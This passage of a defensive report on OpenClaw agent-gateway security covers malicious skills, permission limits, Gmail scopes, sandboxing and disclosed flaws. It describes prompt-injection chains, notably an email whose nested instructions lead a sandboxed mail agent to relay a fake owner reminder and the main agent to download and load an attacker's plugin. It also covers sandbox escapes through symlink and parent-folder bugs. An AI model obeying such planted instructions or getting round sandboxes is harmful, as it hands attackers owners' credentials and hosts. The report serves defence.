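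By the start of February 2026, criminals had published many such skills in a campaign that researchers call ClawHavoc. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) says that publishers needed only a file of instructions and an account more than a week old. It also reports that attackers copied the names of popular skills and inflated the ratings and download counts of their own skills. Their programs stole SSH keys, browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and access keys for language models.

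The main counts are again hard to compare:

- The security company Koi found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or 12%, and later raised its total to 824 as the marketplace grew.
- By 5 February, Antiy CERT had attributed at least 1,184 to just twelve publisher accounts, one of which had contributed 677.
- Straiker found at least 71 among 3,505, or 2%, according to The Hacker News.

The percentage can change greatly depending on whether it is calculated before or after the marketplace removes skills from a few prolific accounts. Download figures are a poor guide to the number of victims. In MITRE's poisoned-skill case, researchers exploited weaknesses in the marketplace to make their own skill appear popular, and it passed 4,000 downloads within an hour. MITRE nevertheless rates attacks through third-party skills as "realized", meaning they have happened outside demonstrations. It rates most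 other techniques in its investigation only as "demonstrated".

### What screening has changed

ClawHub now checks skills before publication. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) describe the process and its results for 67,453 skills on 31 May. They work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, which supplies one of the scanners, but they publish the data.

Three kinds of scanner examine each skill. VirusTotal compares files with known malware, a second scanner searches for dangerous patterns in code and text, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector assesses what the instructions would let an agent do. A language model, nearly always GPT-5.5, then gives a verdict based on their findings and information about the publisher. It classified 206 skills (0.3%) as malicious and 25,504 (37.8%) as suspicious.

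The scanners rarely agree. Of the skills flagged by any scanner, 81.9% were flagged by only one. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 malicious skills and SkillSpector only 14, while 50 had no warning from any scanner. Koc and colleagues reasonably conclude that a marketplace should not rely on one scanner, because each looks for something different. They also warn against using their figures to estimate how common malicious skills are, since the verdicts are automated and people have not checked them all.

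A "suspicious" verdict is a weak basis for a decision. It covers unclear descriptions and unusually broad access as well as possible attacks, and one of OpenClaw's maintainers received it for a genuine skill that controls a television device. More than a third of skills receive this verdict, so owners may learn to ignore it. SkillSpector's warnings about data leaving the machine are also slightly more common among clean skills than suspicious ones. Koc and colleagues give the example of an email summariser that sends summaries to a channel its owner has chosen, much like the morning-mail assistant.

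Screening has not kept all malware out of skill marketplaces. *MalSkills* (2026) found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three marketplaces that advertised security checks, including ClawHub. VirusTotal had labelled another skill harmless because the dangerous instructions were on an outside website, where the skill's text sent the agent. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 25 June 2026) reported more malicious skills, including two that stole data from Macs.

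None of ClawHub's scanners fully observes what a skill does when an agent uses it. Running each skill in a sandbox would give better evidence, but Koc and colleagues consider this hard to do for a whole marketplace. Digital signatures were still only a proposal in May. They would let an owner confirm who published a skill and that nobody had altered it, which would make impersonation harder, but a criminal could still sign a malicious skill.

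A more cautious model would help against only some of these routes, and software updates would not cover them all:

| Route | What the victim must do | Is the model involved? | Which fix applies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-25253 | Open a malicious page after signing in to the control page | No | Version 2026.1.29 or later, and a new token if the old one may have leaked |
| ClawJacked | Visit a malicious site while using a guessable gateway password | Not in the break-in | Version 2026.2.25 or later, and a long random password or token |
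| AutoJack | Run a browsing agent on the same machine as the flawed AutoGen Studio | Only to open the page | The corrected source code, with the browsing agent kept separate |
| Exposed gateway | Make the gateway reachable without an effective login | Not in gaining access | Local-only access, a login and correct proxy settings |
| Node and gateway flaws | Run an affected version | In some chains | Current software, role checks on every request and no unused nodes |
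| Malicious skill | Install it, and sometimes run a program it recommends | Usually, because it reads the instructions | Careful selection, screening and limits on what the skill can reach |

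## Which permissions can be narrowed, and what does each restriction cost?

An owner can limit an agent in three places. The gateway can block a tool call, the operating system can deny access to a file, and an outside service such as Gmail can reject a request that the agent's token does not cover. The place matters most after a break-in, because an attacker who has stolen the gateway's token can rewrite the gateway's rules but still can't send mail with a read-only Gmail token.

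OpenClaw advises owners to start with the smallest access that works and widen it as they gain confidence. This advice suits a fixed job, such as handling the morning email, better than it suits a general assistant. The owner of a general assistant can't list its jobs in advance, so they will discover each restriction when a request fails.

### Who may message the agent

The gateway checks who sent a chat message before passing it to the model. OpenClaw offers four policies for private messages: a pairing code for unknown senders (the default), a fixed allowlist, open access, or no private messages at all. Pairing codes expire after an hour, and by default the gateway keeps at most three requests waiting per channel, so a stranger can't flood the owner with requests. Under a fixed allowlist, unknown senders don't get a code. The morning-mail assistant has one user, so an allowlist with only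 that person on it blocks nobody who needs access. A family would have to add each member, and everyone on the list can direct the same tools.

A sender list stops strangers from sending the agent requests directly, but it doesn't control whose words the model reads once a run has started. When an approved person replies in a group, OpenClaw's gateway by default also passes on quoted messages and earlier parts of the thread, whoever wrote them. A stricter setting drops text from people not on the list, but then the agent can't answer "What do you think of Anna's plan?" unless Anna is on the list too. An intermediate setting keeps only the message the approved person explicitly quoted.

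### Which tools each agent has

If the owner removes a tool, the gateway refuses any call to it, whatever led the model to make the call. OpenClaw publishes a hardened starting configuration that allows messaging tools but blocks tools for files, commands and automation. This configuration would have stopped both of veganmosfet's email attacks before anything reached the disk. It would also break the morning-mail assistant, which could not save an invoice or read mail through a command-line program. Its owner would have to add a dedicated tool for each of those jobs.

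One gateway can run several agents with different permissions. OpenClaw's documentation includes three sample profiles: full access without a sandbox, read-only tools with a read-only workspace, and no file or shell access but permission to send messages. An owner can therefore keep a powerful agent for their own requests and have a restricted one read their email. The restricted agent can't act on what it reads, so if an email asks for a meeting, the owner has to pass the request to the other agent.

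Separating a weak mail agent from a powerful agent fails if the mail agent can ask the powerful one for help, because a misled mail agent could then get the powerful one to act for it. OpenClaw's hardened configuration therefore blocks the tools that start other sessions or send messages to them. Owners can also undo a restriction by accident, since a strict profile for the whole gateway has no effect on an agent whose own profile is broader. OpenClaw's built-in security check looks for this conflict.

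Messaging tools need limits as well. By default, an agent that can send messages can send them to any conversation on any connected service. The morning summary goes to one Telegram chat, so confining the agent to that chat breaks nothing and removes one way of getting stolen text to an outsider. The same limit would prevent a general assistant from telling a friend on WhatsApp that the owner is running late.

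### Which folders it may read or write

OpenClaw can restrict its file tools to the agent's workspace, but this doesn't limit the shell, so it achieves little while the agent has unrestricted shell access. Running the gateway under its own operating-system account, with access only to a few chosen folders, limits both the file tools and the shell.

Either version, if applied properly, keeps the agent away from SSH keys and from start-up files that an attacker could use to run code later. It also breaks requests such as "find the lease I signed last spring", unless the owner first copies the lease somewhere the agent can read. The workspace is a poor place to store invoices because OpenClaw has loaded plugins from there.

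The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security agency, wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The document gives an invented example of excessive write access, in which a company lets an agent write almost anywhere on its computers so that it can install updates. An insider asks the agent to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs. A gateway normally writes its own transcripts, so a home user could follow this advice only by regularly copying them to another account or machine.

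### Which programs it may run

The gateway can also enforce an allowlist of programs, which would have blocked the downloaded script in March. The list works best when it is short and limited to single-purpose programs. *Interpreters*, such as the programs that run Python or JavaScript, execute any code they receive, so a list that includes one permits nearly everything. OpenClaw has an option that still requires approval when the code is written directly in the command.

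An allowlist can also fail to block unapproved commands. The security company Cyera disclosed a flaw of this kind in OpenClaw, according to The Hacker News' *Four OpenClaw Flaws Enable Data Theft, Privilege Escalation, and Persistence* (2026). OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.4.22.

This restriction limits a general assistant more than any other does, because much of the assistant's usefulness comes from writing small scripts for unplanned jobs, such as renaming 400 photographs by date. The morning-mail assistant loses nothing if it has a proper mail tool, because it then doesn't need to run any programs.

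### Whether it may change its own settings or add-ons

Since the April repair of its configuration guard, OpenClaw lets an agent change only the settings for prompts, model choice and when the agent responds to mentions. These are less dangerous than the command settings, but a misled agent could still leave itself worse instructions or switch to a model that is easier to deceive. OpenClaw recommends denying both the settings tool and the scheduling tool to any agent that handles untrusted content. Blocking only restarts still lets the settings tool change the configuration and install updates.

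Without these scheduling tools, an email can't make the agent schedule a job that remains after the run ends. The owner also can't tell that agent to "do this every Friday" and has to set the time themselves. The seven o'clock run still works because the gateway's scheduler starts it.

OpenClaw reserves some of these tools for the owner, which works only if the gateway can identify the owner. In another flaw Cyera disclosed, the gateway accepted a caller's claim to be the owner without verifying it, so another program on the same machine could take control of the settings and the schedule. The gateway now issues separate tokens to owners and others, and uses the token to determine whether a caller is the owner.

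OpenClaw recommends allowing only plugins on an explicit list, each at an exact version the owner has inspected. This would have kept the February plugin from loading, but a fixed version also misses security patches until the owner updates it by hand. A scan before installation is no substitute for the list. Trail of Bits' *machine learning* blog page reports that the company's researchers bypassed ClawHub's malicious-skill detector and several other scanners. Agents can also write skills, and OpenClaw's Skill Workshop feature lets the owner review a proposed skill before it changes how the agent works.

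### Which credentials it holds

Anyone who has a credential can use it, so it is safest not to give it to the gateway at all. OpenClaw tells owners to make the configuration file readable only by their own account. This stops other users of the computer from reading the file, but not an agent that runs under the same account. OpenClaw 2.0 added a local store for secrets, but according to ClawBeat it does not encrypt them on disk.

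The agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job is finished. Google's access tokens last about an hour, but a gateway that works unattended also stores a longer-lived token to get new ones. If the owner didn't let the gateway store that token, they would have to sign in every morning before the summary could start.

### Gmail's scopes

When someone connects a program to Gmail, Google asks them to approve one or more *scopes*, each permitting a set of operations. Google's servers check every request against the scopes of the program's access token. Instructions in an email can't bypass this check, and it still applies after an attacker takes over the whole computer, as long as the token is the attacker's only way into the account.

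| Scope | What the token permits | Use for the morning mail |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Read every message, attachment and mail setting | Summaries and invoices, but no saved drafts |
| Send | Send mail, without reading any | None |
| Compose | Create, change and send drafts | Draft replies, with an unwanted power to send |
| Modify | Read, draft, send, label, archive and move to the bin | The whole job, and much more |
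| Full | Everything above, plus immediate permanent deletion | Needed only by some older types of mail program |

Google offers no scope that permits drafting mail but not sending it, so an owner who wants "drafts only" has to rely on a mail tool that lacks a send function. This works well against a misled model, but not against code running under the same account, which could take the token and send mail directly.

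Scopes also don't distinguish between messages, so an assistant that needs only the mail that arrived overnight gets a read-only token for the whole mailbox. Modify access lets it move mail to Gmail's bin, where it normally stays for 30 days, while full access also allows immediate permanent deletion. That difference matters for accidents like Yue's. Programs that reach Gmail through IMAP, the general standard for reading mail, need full access, so a command-line mail program often requires the broadest permission.

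### Why read-only access still exposes password resets

Many websites let anyone who can read a user's email reset that user's password. An attacker can enter the user's address in a "forgotten password" form, and the site sends a reset link or code only to that address. An agent with read-only access to the mailbox can read that message. If the attacker has misled the agent, it could then pass on the link or code through a web request or a chat message, neither of which requires Gmail permissions. The attacker could use it to take over an account that the agent never had access to.

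Some evidence from a related product suggests that reading can be enough to cause a leak. Trail of Bits tested Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, and found four prompt injection techniques that could extract private Gmail data through its assistant. This was an audit of a browser assistant, not an attack on a gateway, and it concerned private mail in general, not reset codes.

An agent that has no web access and cannot message outsiders has no way to pass the code on. Owners can also protect important accounts with a second factor that does not arrive by email, such as a security key, so that the reset message alone is not enough to get in. The most reliable measure is to keep reset messages out of the agent's mailbox.

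### A separate mailbox with forwarding

The owner can open a second mailbox for the agent, set the main one to forward selected mail to it, and give the agent a token for the second mailbox only. Because Gmail applies the forwarding filter on its own servers, this setup limits the agent's access by sender or subject, which the scopes can't do.

The filter is hard to write. One that forwards everything except password resets will let through a reset whose wording the owner didn't anticipate. One that forwards only mail from named senders is safer, but it leaves out first messages from new people, which the morning summary is supposed to cover. The stricter filter works well for invoices, because most people know who bills them.

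The other drawbacks are smaller. The agent can't search old mail, and a draft saved in the second mailbox would go out from the wrong address. Forwarding sometimes makes legitimate mail fail DMARC, the check on the sender's domain. The owner also can't safely use the new address for account recovery, because reset messages would then arrive in the mailbox the agent reads. The arrangement stops protecting the main mailbox if an attacker's code runs in the user session, because the owner's browser is probably signed in to that mailbox there.

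### What approvals stop

Approvals let an owner give the agent a risky permission without giving up all control over it, and could have stopped both the February download and the thefts in Varonis's tests. OpenClaw ties each approval to the exact request, so the agent can't get consent for one command and use it for another. If a command runs a script, the gateway refuses to proceed unless it can identify exactly one file on the computer. Even with these checks, a harmful request can look harmless.

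The agencies recommend human approval for actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as resetting a system, opening an outgoing network connection or deleting important records. They say the designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

People may also stop reading the requests. Researchers who study browser warnings have long found that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. The evidence about agents is mostly indirect. Meta has remarked on blind confirmation, and the agencies have observed that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, but neither observation measures how often a gateway's owner would approve a malicious request. Someone who confirms ten routine actions a day answers about 3,650 requests a year, and would have approved many routine requests before a malicious one arrived.

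OpenClaw has introduced an optional "auto mode" that should reduce the number of approval requests and make the remaining ones more meaningful. It applies fixed rules first, reviews low-risk commands that the rules don't cover, and keeps people involved. Its safety depends on how well the review recognises low risk, a judgement that failed in the February attack.

For email, saving a draft may be a better way to get approval than showing a prompt. The owner has to open the draft to send it, so they see the recipient and the text and can correct both. A run at seven in the morning can also finish without waiting for the owner, who can send the drafts later.

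### What the Trail of Bits audit found

All the gateway's restrictions depend on the gateway applying them correctly. In 2026, Trail of Bits examined OpenClaw's code for failures to do so and for other weaknesses. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a machine-written summary of the project's own post, reports 24 confirmed vulnerabilities, of which 2 were high severity, 16 medium, 6 low and none critical. OpenClaw fixed everything that needed action, releasing the fixes in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33, the latter a long-term support release.

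The audit was part of a programme run by OpenAI, which also employs Steinberger and funds the OpenClaw Foundation. Staff at Trail of Bits, a separate company, reviewed the results of the AI-assisted search. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, security engineers check findings before maintainers receive them.

ClawBeat describes several recurring faults. Permissions did not always carry over correctly when one request led to further steps. Suppose the morning-mail assistant may not run commands but asks a helper agent to process an attachment. If the restriction isn't applied to the helper too, the helper may run a command instead. The gateway also sometimes used several internal names for the same thing, so a rule written for one name might not cover the others.

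A related fault occurred when the gateway checked one object and then acted on another. For example, it might confirm that a file path leads to the invoice folder, then write to that path after it has been changed to lead elsewhere. The gateway can prevent this by making the check and the action refer to the same object, much as Hardy's capabilities did.

Some running tasks also kept access that the owner had withdrawn. If an owner removes a person from the allowlist at noon, a task that started at eleven might continue with the old permission. To prevent this, a gateway has to check permissions again at each step. The government agencies had warned in May that an attacker can exploit a "stale 'allow' decision" if a system checks permissions only at start-up.

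The absence of critical findings is reassuring about the code, but it doesn't change what the default permissions allow.

### The morning mail, before and after

The table shows the restrictions applied to the example, assuming the owner wants the mail agent to do only this job and is willing to copy reply texts by hand.

| Permission | Typical installation | Narrowed version | Enforced by | What the owner gives up |
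|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages to the agent | Anyone the owner has paired | The owner only | Gateway | Use by other people |
| Mailbox | Read, send and delete in the main mailbox | Read-only token for a second mailbox with filtered mail | Google | Old mail, and some mail from new senders |
| Replies | Send as the owner | Reply text inside the Telegram summary | Google, because the token can't send | Drafts waiting in the mailbox |
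| Other messages | Any conversation on any channel | One Telegram chat, without links | Gateway | Messages to other people |
| Files | The owner's whole account | New files in the invoice folder | Filing tool and operating system | Help with other documents |
| Programs and web | Shell and browser | Neither | Gateway | Scripts and web research |
| Settings, schedule, add-ons | Some changes by the agent | No changes by the agent | Gateway | Changes requested by chat |
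| Paired devices | Any connected node | None | Gateway | Camera, location and remote commands |

With these limits, neither of the email attacks from early 2026 could download or run a program. An attacker could still make the agent produce a false summary, misleading reply text or a wrongly named invoice, and the owner might act on any of them. The gateway enforces most of the limits in the table, so an attacker could undo those with a stolen gateway token or a flaw like those in the audit. The two limits that Google enforces would hold unless the attacker also reached the owner's signed-in browser.

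Few people would accept all of these restrictions on an assistant they installed to do everything. Adding a second agent that has broader permissions but never reads email or web pages from strangers restores much of the lost usefulness. But the owner then has to keep the two agents separate and avoid pasting a stranger's email into the second agent's chat.

### How this compares with official advice

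The narrowed version follows much of the joint guidance. The agencies recommend the minimum access for each task, an approved list of tools and versions, separate roles for reading and acting, and a ban on agents changing their own privileges. They cite an email assistant with write access to any inbox as an example of excessive permission. They also describe phishing emails that lead an "email-monitoring" agent to download malware, much like what veganmosfet demonstrated.

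OpenClaw's defaults differ from the most important parts of this advice. The agencies recommend that owners give an agent little access at first and extend it in stages, but OpenClaw by default runs commands without approval and with the account's full rights. Its hardened configuration is much closer to the advice, but the owner has to choose it.

The agencies wrote their guidance for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, and some of it is more than a household could implement. They recommend a cryptographic identity for each agent, a central service that authorises every request and, for high-stakes actions, agreement among several agents as well as a person. They support their advice with invented scenarios rather than measurements, so readers can't tell from it how much risk each control removes.

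The agencies' strictest rule is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, and in August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals the same advice. Read literally, the rule excludes the typical morning-mail assistant, because a personal mailbox contains medical letters and reset codes. Even the narrowed version complies only if the forwarding filter keeps sensitive mail out. The agencies also ask organisations to consider whether a repetitive task needs an agent. Filing invoices from known suppliers does not, because an ordinary script can match the sender and save the attachment without a language model.

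## What does isolation protect, and where has it failed?

Most of the restrictions on the narrowed morning-mail assistant work only while the gateway enforces them. Isolation adds limits that the gateway doesn't control. The operating system or a virtual machine may enforce them, or the agent may run on a different computer from the owner's files. Thoughtworks, which restricts OpenClaw on its own managed systems, writes in *So, you want to run OpenClaw?* that no sandbox removes the trade-off between access and security. It describes sandboxing as a choice about what an agent may access and what losses its owner could tolerate.

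### From a separate account to a separate computer

Running the gateway under a separate operating-system account is the weakest of the usual forms of isolation. File permissions then keep the gateway out of the owner's documents, SSH keys and browser profile. The two accounts still share an operating system, a network connection and any folder open to all users, which on some Linux systems has included home folders.

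A *container* restricts a group of programs to its own set of files, processes and network connections. The *kernel*, the core of the operating system, keeps them from opening any file outside that set. However, they share the kernel with everything else on the machine, so a kernel flaw can let them escape. A badly chosen shared folder can also let them escape, even if the kernel has no flaw.

A *virtual machine* (VM) imitates a whole computer and runs its own kernel. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break out through the software that runs the VM, which is usually harder. Docker, best known for containers, now sells small VMs for running agents, including OpenClaw.

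A separate computer protects the owner's laptop better, because the attacker has to cross a network to reach it. A rented server is also off the home network, unlike a Mac mini in the next room, but it is easier to expose to the internet by mistake. Many of the gateways in the SecurityScorecard scan were on such servers. Thoughtworks recommends a dedicated cloud VM or a separate machine, with a separate user account as the minimum.

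The table assumes that the whole gateway runs inside the boundary.

| Where the gateway runs | Owner's files | Owner's saved passwords and keys | Home network | Mailbox the agent has a token for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's own account | Open | Mostly open | Open | Open, within the token's scopes |
| Separate account | Shielded, if permissions keep other accounts out | Shielded, on the same condition | Open | No change |
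| Container | Shielded, except for shared folders | Shielded, unless the owner passes them in | Open, unless the owner limits connections | No change |
| Virtual machine | As for a container, with a stronger barrier | As for a container, with a stronger barrier | Open, unless the owner limits connections | No change |
| Separate computer at home | Shielded, unless shared over the network | Shielded, unless the owner signs in there | Open, unless the computer has its own network segment | No change |
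| Rented server | Shielded, except for copies on the server | Shielded, unless the owner signs in there | Shielded, unless something links back to it | No change |

If the owner pairs their laptop as a node with a gateway on a rented server, the gateway can send commands to the laptop, so running the gateway on a separate machine no longer offers much protection.

### Why the last column never changes

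Isolating the host does not protect an account whose token the agent still holds. Google's servers accept the same request from a locked-down VM as from the owner's laptop. In Varonis's tests, the agent sent credentials to "Dan" from a mailbox it had permission to use, so running it on a separate computer would not have prevented this. Only a narrower scope, a second mailbox or a limit on sending would have helped.

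The gateway can keep the email token outside the sandbox and give the sandboxed agent a mail tool instead, so a malicious script in the sandbox has no token to copy. For a similar reason, OpenClaw doesn't pass the host's environment variables, which often contain access keys, to commands in its sandbox. A misled model can still call the mail tool, but the attacker can't take the token and use it elsewhere for weeks.

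### What OpenClaw's sandbox contains

OpenClaw's own sandbox encloses the agent's tools, not the whole gateway. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, as it stood in May 2026, lists three modes:

- *off*, in which tools run directly on the host;
- *non-main*, in which every agent session except the owner's main conversation uses the sandbox;
- *all*, in which every session uses it.

The `non-main` mode suits an owner who trusts their own requests and distrusts group chats. It suits email less well, because if the owner asks for a mail summary in the main conversation, the agent reads strangers' messages while it has access to tools that run on the host. The March attack began with such a request. The seven o'clock run has the same weakness if it belongs to the main session, so the morning-mail assistant needs the `all` mode.

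A separate setting controls access to the agent's workspace. By default, sandboxed tools see only their own folder, but the owner can let them read the real workspace, or read and write to it. Write access weakens the boundary because anything a malicious program saves there is also saved on the host. For example, the program could change a skill, and an agent outside the sandbox might later follow the altered instructions.

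Filing invoices doesn't require that much access. The owner can share only the invoice folder with the container, and the tools can then write to it directly. OpenClaw warns that shared folders bypass the sandbox's own file system, and it blocks sharing of certain sensitive folders.

By default, all of an agent's sandboxed sessions share one container, so a file from a malicious email on Monday may still be there on Tuesday. Giving each session its own container avoids this but is somewhat slower and less convenient.

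The gateway process always stays outside the sandbox, along with its credentials and any plugins that run inside the process. The owner can also permit *elevated* commands, which run on the host or a paired node even when the session has a sandbox, so a mail agent should have no access to them. A banned tool stays banned regardless of the sandbox settings.

Other products leave similar gaps. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes an operating-system sandbox for Claude Code's shell commands and any processes they start. Claude's file tools and the outside programs that supply it with other tools run outside that sandbox. OpenClaw says its own sandbox is "not a perfect security boundary" but materially limits access to files and processes.

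### The default after version 2.0

OpenClaw's sandbox still appears to be off by default. The May documentation and ClawBeat's summary of the report on version 2.0 both describe it that way, and OpenClaw's announcement of that version doesn't mention sandboxing.

ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw’s Security Boundaries* (2026), a machine-written summary of a blog post, describes the most recent test, which used version 2026.9.3. An agent on a Mac mini read, changed and deleted files outside its workspace and ran shell commands on the host. OpenClaw's built-in security check reported a critical problem because sandboxing was off while a small language model had web access. The agent refused one request to create a file outside the workspace, but the refusal came from the model, and a differently worded request might have succeeded.

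A test of one installation can't establish the default, since the tester may have changed a setting. Owners can check their own installation with an OpenClaw command that displays the sandbox mode in effect.

Version 2.0 also has two features that an owner could mistake for isolation. The first lets several people share a session with different rights. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026) reports that the developers say these controls are not a security boundary. The second is an incognito mode, which keeps the conversation off the disk. Tools can still write files and contact outside services in this mode, so it would not stop a malicious script. One default has become safer, though, because the new installer stops a network installation that would leave the gateway open without a login.

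### How limits on outgoing connections work

A home router normally blocks connections that start from outside, but it lets programs on the home network connect out. Attackers exploit this with code that connects out from inside the network, like the script in the March demonstration.

Limiting outgoing connections closes that route. A firewall blocks all connections from the sandbox except those to a *proxy*, a program that makes connections on the sandbox's behalf. When a program in the sandbox requests a site, the proxy connects only if the site's name is on an allowlist. Thoughtworks calls this the most underrated control for agent safety, and Docker builds such a proxy into its VMs.

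The morning-mail gateway needs to reach only Google, Telegram and the model provider. With only those on the list, the agent could not have fetched the web page in the March attack or downloaded the script, and the script could not have connected to the attacker. The February download came from a public code-sharing site, which a programmer might well have put on the list. An agent that does general web research can't work with a short list.

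OpenClaw's Docker sandbox is stricter still, with no network access by default. This works for filing invoices, but a skill that needs to download software will fail, and the owner may then allow network access for every task. The restriction also doesn't cover the gateway, which has to contact Telegram and the model provider, so a misled agent could still put stolen text in a message unless the gateway restricts the recipients.

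Data can leak even with a good allowlist. The proxy can usually identify the site a program contacts but can't read the encrypted contents. If Gmail is on the list, malicious code could use a token for the attacker's own Gmail account to upload the owner's files there, and the traffic would look like an ordinary connection to Google. A program can also leak stolen data by putting it in the domain names it looks up, but routing those lookups through the proxy prevents this.

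Limits on file access and network access also depend on each other, and Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues for using both together. A program that can read every file but has no network access can't send them anywhere directly. But if it can also write to a start-up folder, it can leave code there for a program outside the sandbox that does have network access.

### What OpenShell and NemoClaw add

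OpenClaw can use NVIDIA's OpenShell, a runtime that creates and manages sandboxes for agents, instead of Docker. The tools then run in a remote environment while the gateway stays where it was. The owner has to choose between two ways of handling files.

In *mirror* mode, OpenClaw copies the local workspace into the sandbox before each command and copies the result back. This is convenient for someone who edits the same files, but it also brings malicious changes back to the owner's machine. In *remote* mode, OpenClaw copies the workspace into the sandbox once and leaves later changes there. This contains an attack better, but the invoices also stay in the sandbox until the owner fetches them.

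OpenShell doesn't yet support a sandboxed browser. By October, OpenClaw's *Podman backend* described built-in support for Podman, a local alternative to Docker. Podman can run containers without administrator rights, so an attacker who broke out of a container would have fewer rights on the host. The Podman backend doesn't support a sandboxed browser either.

NemoClaw is NVIDIA's ready-made installation of OpenClaw on top of OpenShell. According to NVIDIA's *What's the difference between running OpenClaw with the stock OpenShell community sandbox* (2026), NemoClaw adds to the standard version by filtering sensitive environment variables before they reach the sandbox, making OpenClaw's own folder read-only, and allowing writing in only a few other places. These measures should make it much harder for an attacker to leave behind a changed setting or an extra plugin.

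NemoClaw also removes compilers and some network tools from the sandbox. This adds less protection, because an attacker can bring a compiled program or write a script for any interpreter that remains. The list comes from NVIDIA, not from an independent test. The mailbox token needs the same care as in any other sandbox.

### February 2026: the summary that carried instructions

An obvious defence against the email attack through the Gmail hook was to sandbox the agent that reads the mail. In *BrokenClaw Part 2*, veganmosfet tested this defence with OpenClaw 2026.2.14 and Claude Opus 4.6. The mail agent ran in a container with no shell, no network connection, and little or no access to files. It could only return a summary, but the attack still ran the attacker's code on the host.

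The email had an outer layer for the mail agent and an inner one for the main agent. The outer layer imitated a message from the owner asking the mail agent to repeat a reminder in its summary. In its written reasoning, the mail agent treated this as a request from the owner, separate from the emails it had to summarise, so it passed the text on as a reminder for the owner. The reminder was in fact a request for the main agent to download some files and restart the gateway.

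When the mail agent finished, the gateway woke the main agent and added the summary to its context with the user role. In its written reasoning, the main agent described the reminder as a direct request from the owner that it should handle before the emails. It ran the download and the restart on the host, and the gateway loaded the attacker's plugin as it had in the earlier attack. The random identifiers in OpenClaw's newer markers again made no difference.

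The container held in this attack, and the harm came through the one channel it was supposed to leave open. A summary of untrusted text is also untrusted, however well the sandbox works, because the sender of the email can influence what the summary contains. OpenClaw's hardened configuration blocks the tools that let one session message another, but that would not have helped here because the gateway delivered the summary itself.

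Sending the summary straight to the owner's Telegram, instead of through an agent with a shell, would have removed this route of attack. The `all` mode would probably have stopped the attack too, because the main agent would have been in a container with no network and could not have downloaded the files.

Since then, OpenClaw has corrected parts of this path. Version 2026.3.12 blocks the last step by requiring owners to explicitly trust workspace plugins. GitLab also lists a flaw in which the gateway stored messages between agent sessions as if the user had written them, with no record of their origin. OSV lists a sandbox bypass involving the *heartbeat*, the wake-up mechanism that veganmosfet's attack relied on, and gives 2026.3.31 as the corrected version. Better records of origin make it easier for the main agent to recognise an outsider's words, but they can't guarantee that it will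 ignore those words.

### May 2026: the Claw Chain

In May 2026 Cyera published four flaws that it named the Claw Chain. Two of them broke the sandbox. An attacker first needed code running inside it, perhaps through a malicious plugin or an injected instruction, but a sandbox is meant to contain such code. Cyera's *Four New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities* explains the cause of each flaw and how the maintainers fixed it.

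| Flaw | CVSS score | What went wrong | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing outside the sandbox | 9.6 | The gateway approved a file path, then wrote to it after the path had changed | Check and write through the same open file |
| Reading secrets through approved commands | 8.8 | The gateway checked a command's text, but the shell later replaced a name in it with a secret value | Stricter analysis of commands |
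| Posing as the owner | 7.8 | The gateway believed a program's unproven claim to be the owner | Separate tokens, issued by the gateway |
| Reading outside the sandbox | 7.7 | The gateway approved a file path, then read from it after the path had changed | Check and read through the same open file |

The two file flaws are *time of check to time of use* bugs. After the gateway checked a path but before using it, a program in the sandbox could replace the file with a *symbolic link*, a small file that redirects to another location, and so reach a file on the host.

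An attacker could use three of the flaws from the same starting point. One let the attacker read credentials outside the sandbox, another let them pose as the owner and control the gateway's settings and schedule, and the third let them write outside the sandbox and plant code there for later use. The remaining flaw, which exposed secrets, affected only gateways with an allowlist of commands.

In all four flaws, the code checked one thing and acted on another, so the check did not protect the action. The Trail of Bits audit later found more flaws of this type elsewhere in the code, so the April repairs had not eliminated the problem.

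Cyera supports its warning with counts of publicly accessible gateways, about 65,000 from the search engine Shodan and 180,000 from ZoomEye. These counts are a poor measure of how many owners the Claw Chain affected. The two file flaws were in the OpenShell backend, which an owner has to choose, and Cyera doesn't say how many of the exposed gateways used it. Most owners who had kept the default settings weren't using a sandbox, so a sandbox escape didn't apply to them.

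Cyera reported the flaws to the maintainers on 22 April and says fixes were public the next day. The Next Web's *Four OpenClaw flaws let attackers steal data, escalate privileges, and plant backdoors* gives the corrected version as 2026.4.22. Because that number matches the day before Cyera's date for the fixes, that version may not include all of them. Any later version avoids this uncertainty.

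### July 2026: the folder above the forbidden folder

OpenClaw kept a list of sensitive folders, including those that hold SSH keys and cloud credentials, and returned an error if an owner tried to share one with a container. In July 2026, The Hacker News reported that the security researcher Chinmohan Nayak had found a way around this check.

The gateway checked whether the requested folder was inside a forbidden one, but not whether it contained one. Someone could therefore share the folder that holds every user's home folder, including all the SSH keys. Sharing another parent folder gave the container access to Docker's control connection. A program with that access can start a new container with the whole disk attached, which amounts to full control of the host. OpenClaw's documentation in May had said that the gateway blocked such parent folders.

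Nayak found two more flaws in the filter that controls which environment variables reach commands on the host. These variables can change what a program does, and the gateway's list of dangerous ones was incomplete. He says an attacker could use the three flaws to get from a WhatsApp message to running code on the host, without the earlier foothold that the Claw Chain required. The maintainers rated all three high severity and fixed them in version 2026.6.6.

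They also said that the practical impact depended on an owner's configuration and on whether less trusted input could reach the affected code. This is fair, because the default pairing rule keeps out messages from unknown WhatsApp senders. Shared folders are also set in the sandbox's configuration, so the folder flaw on its own should have been harmless to an owner who shared only the invoice folder. The risk was much greater for an owner who had opened a WhatsApp channel to the public with the shell tool available.

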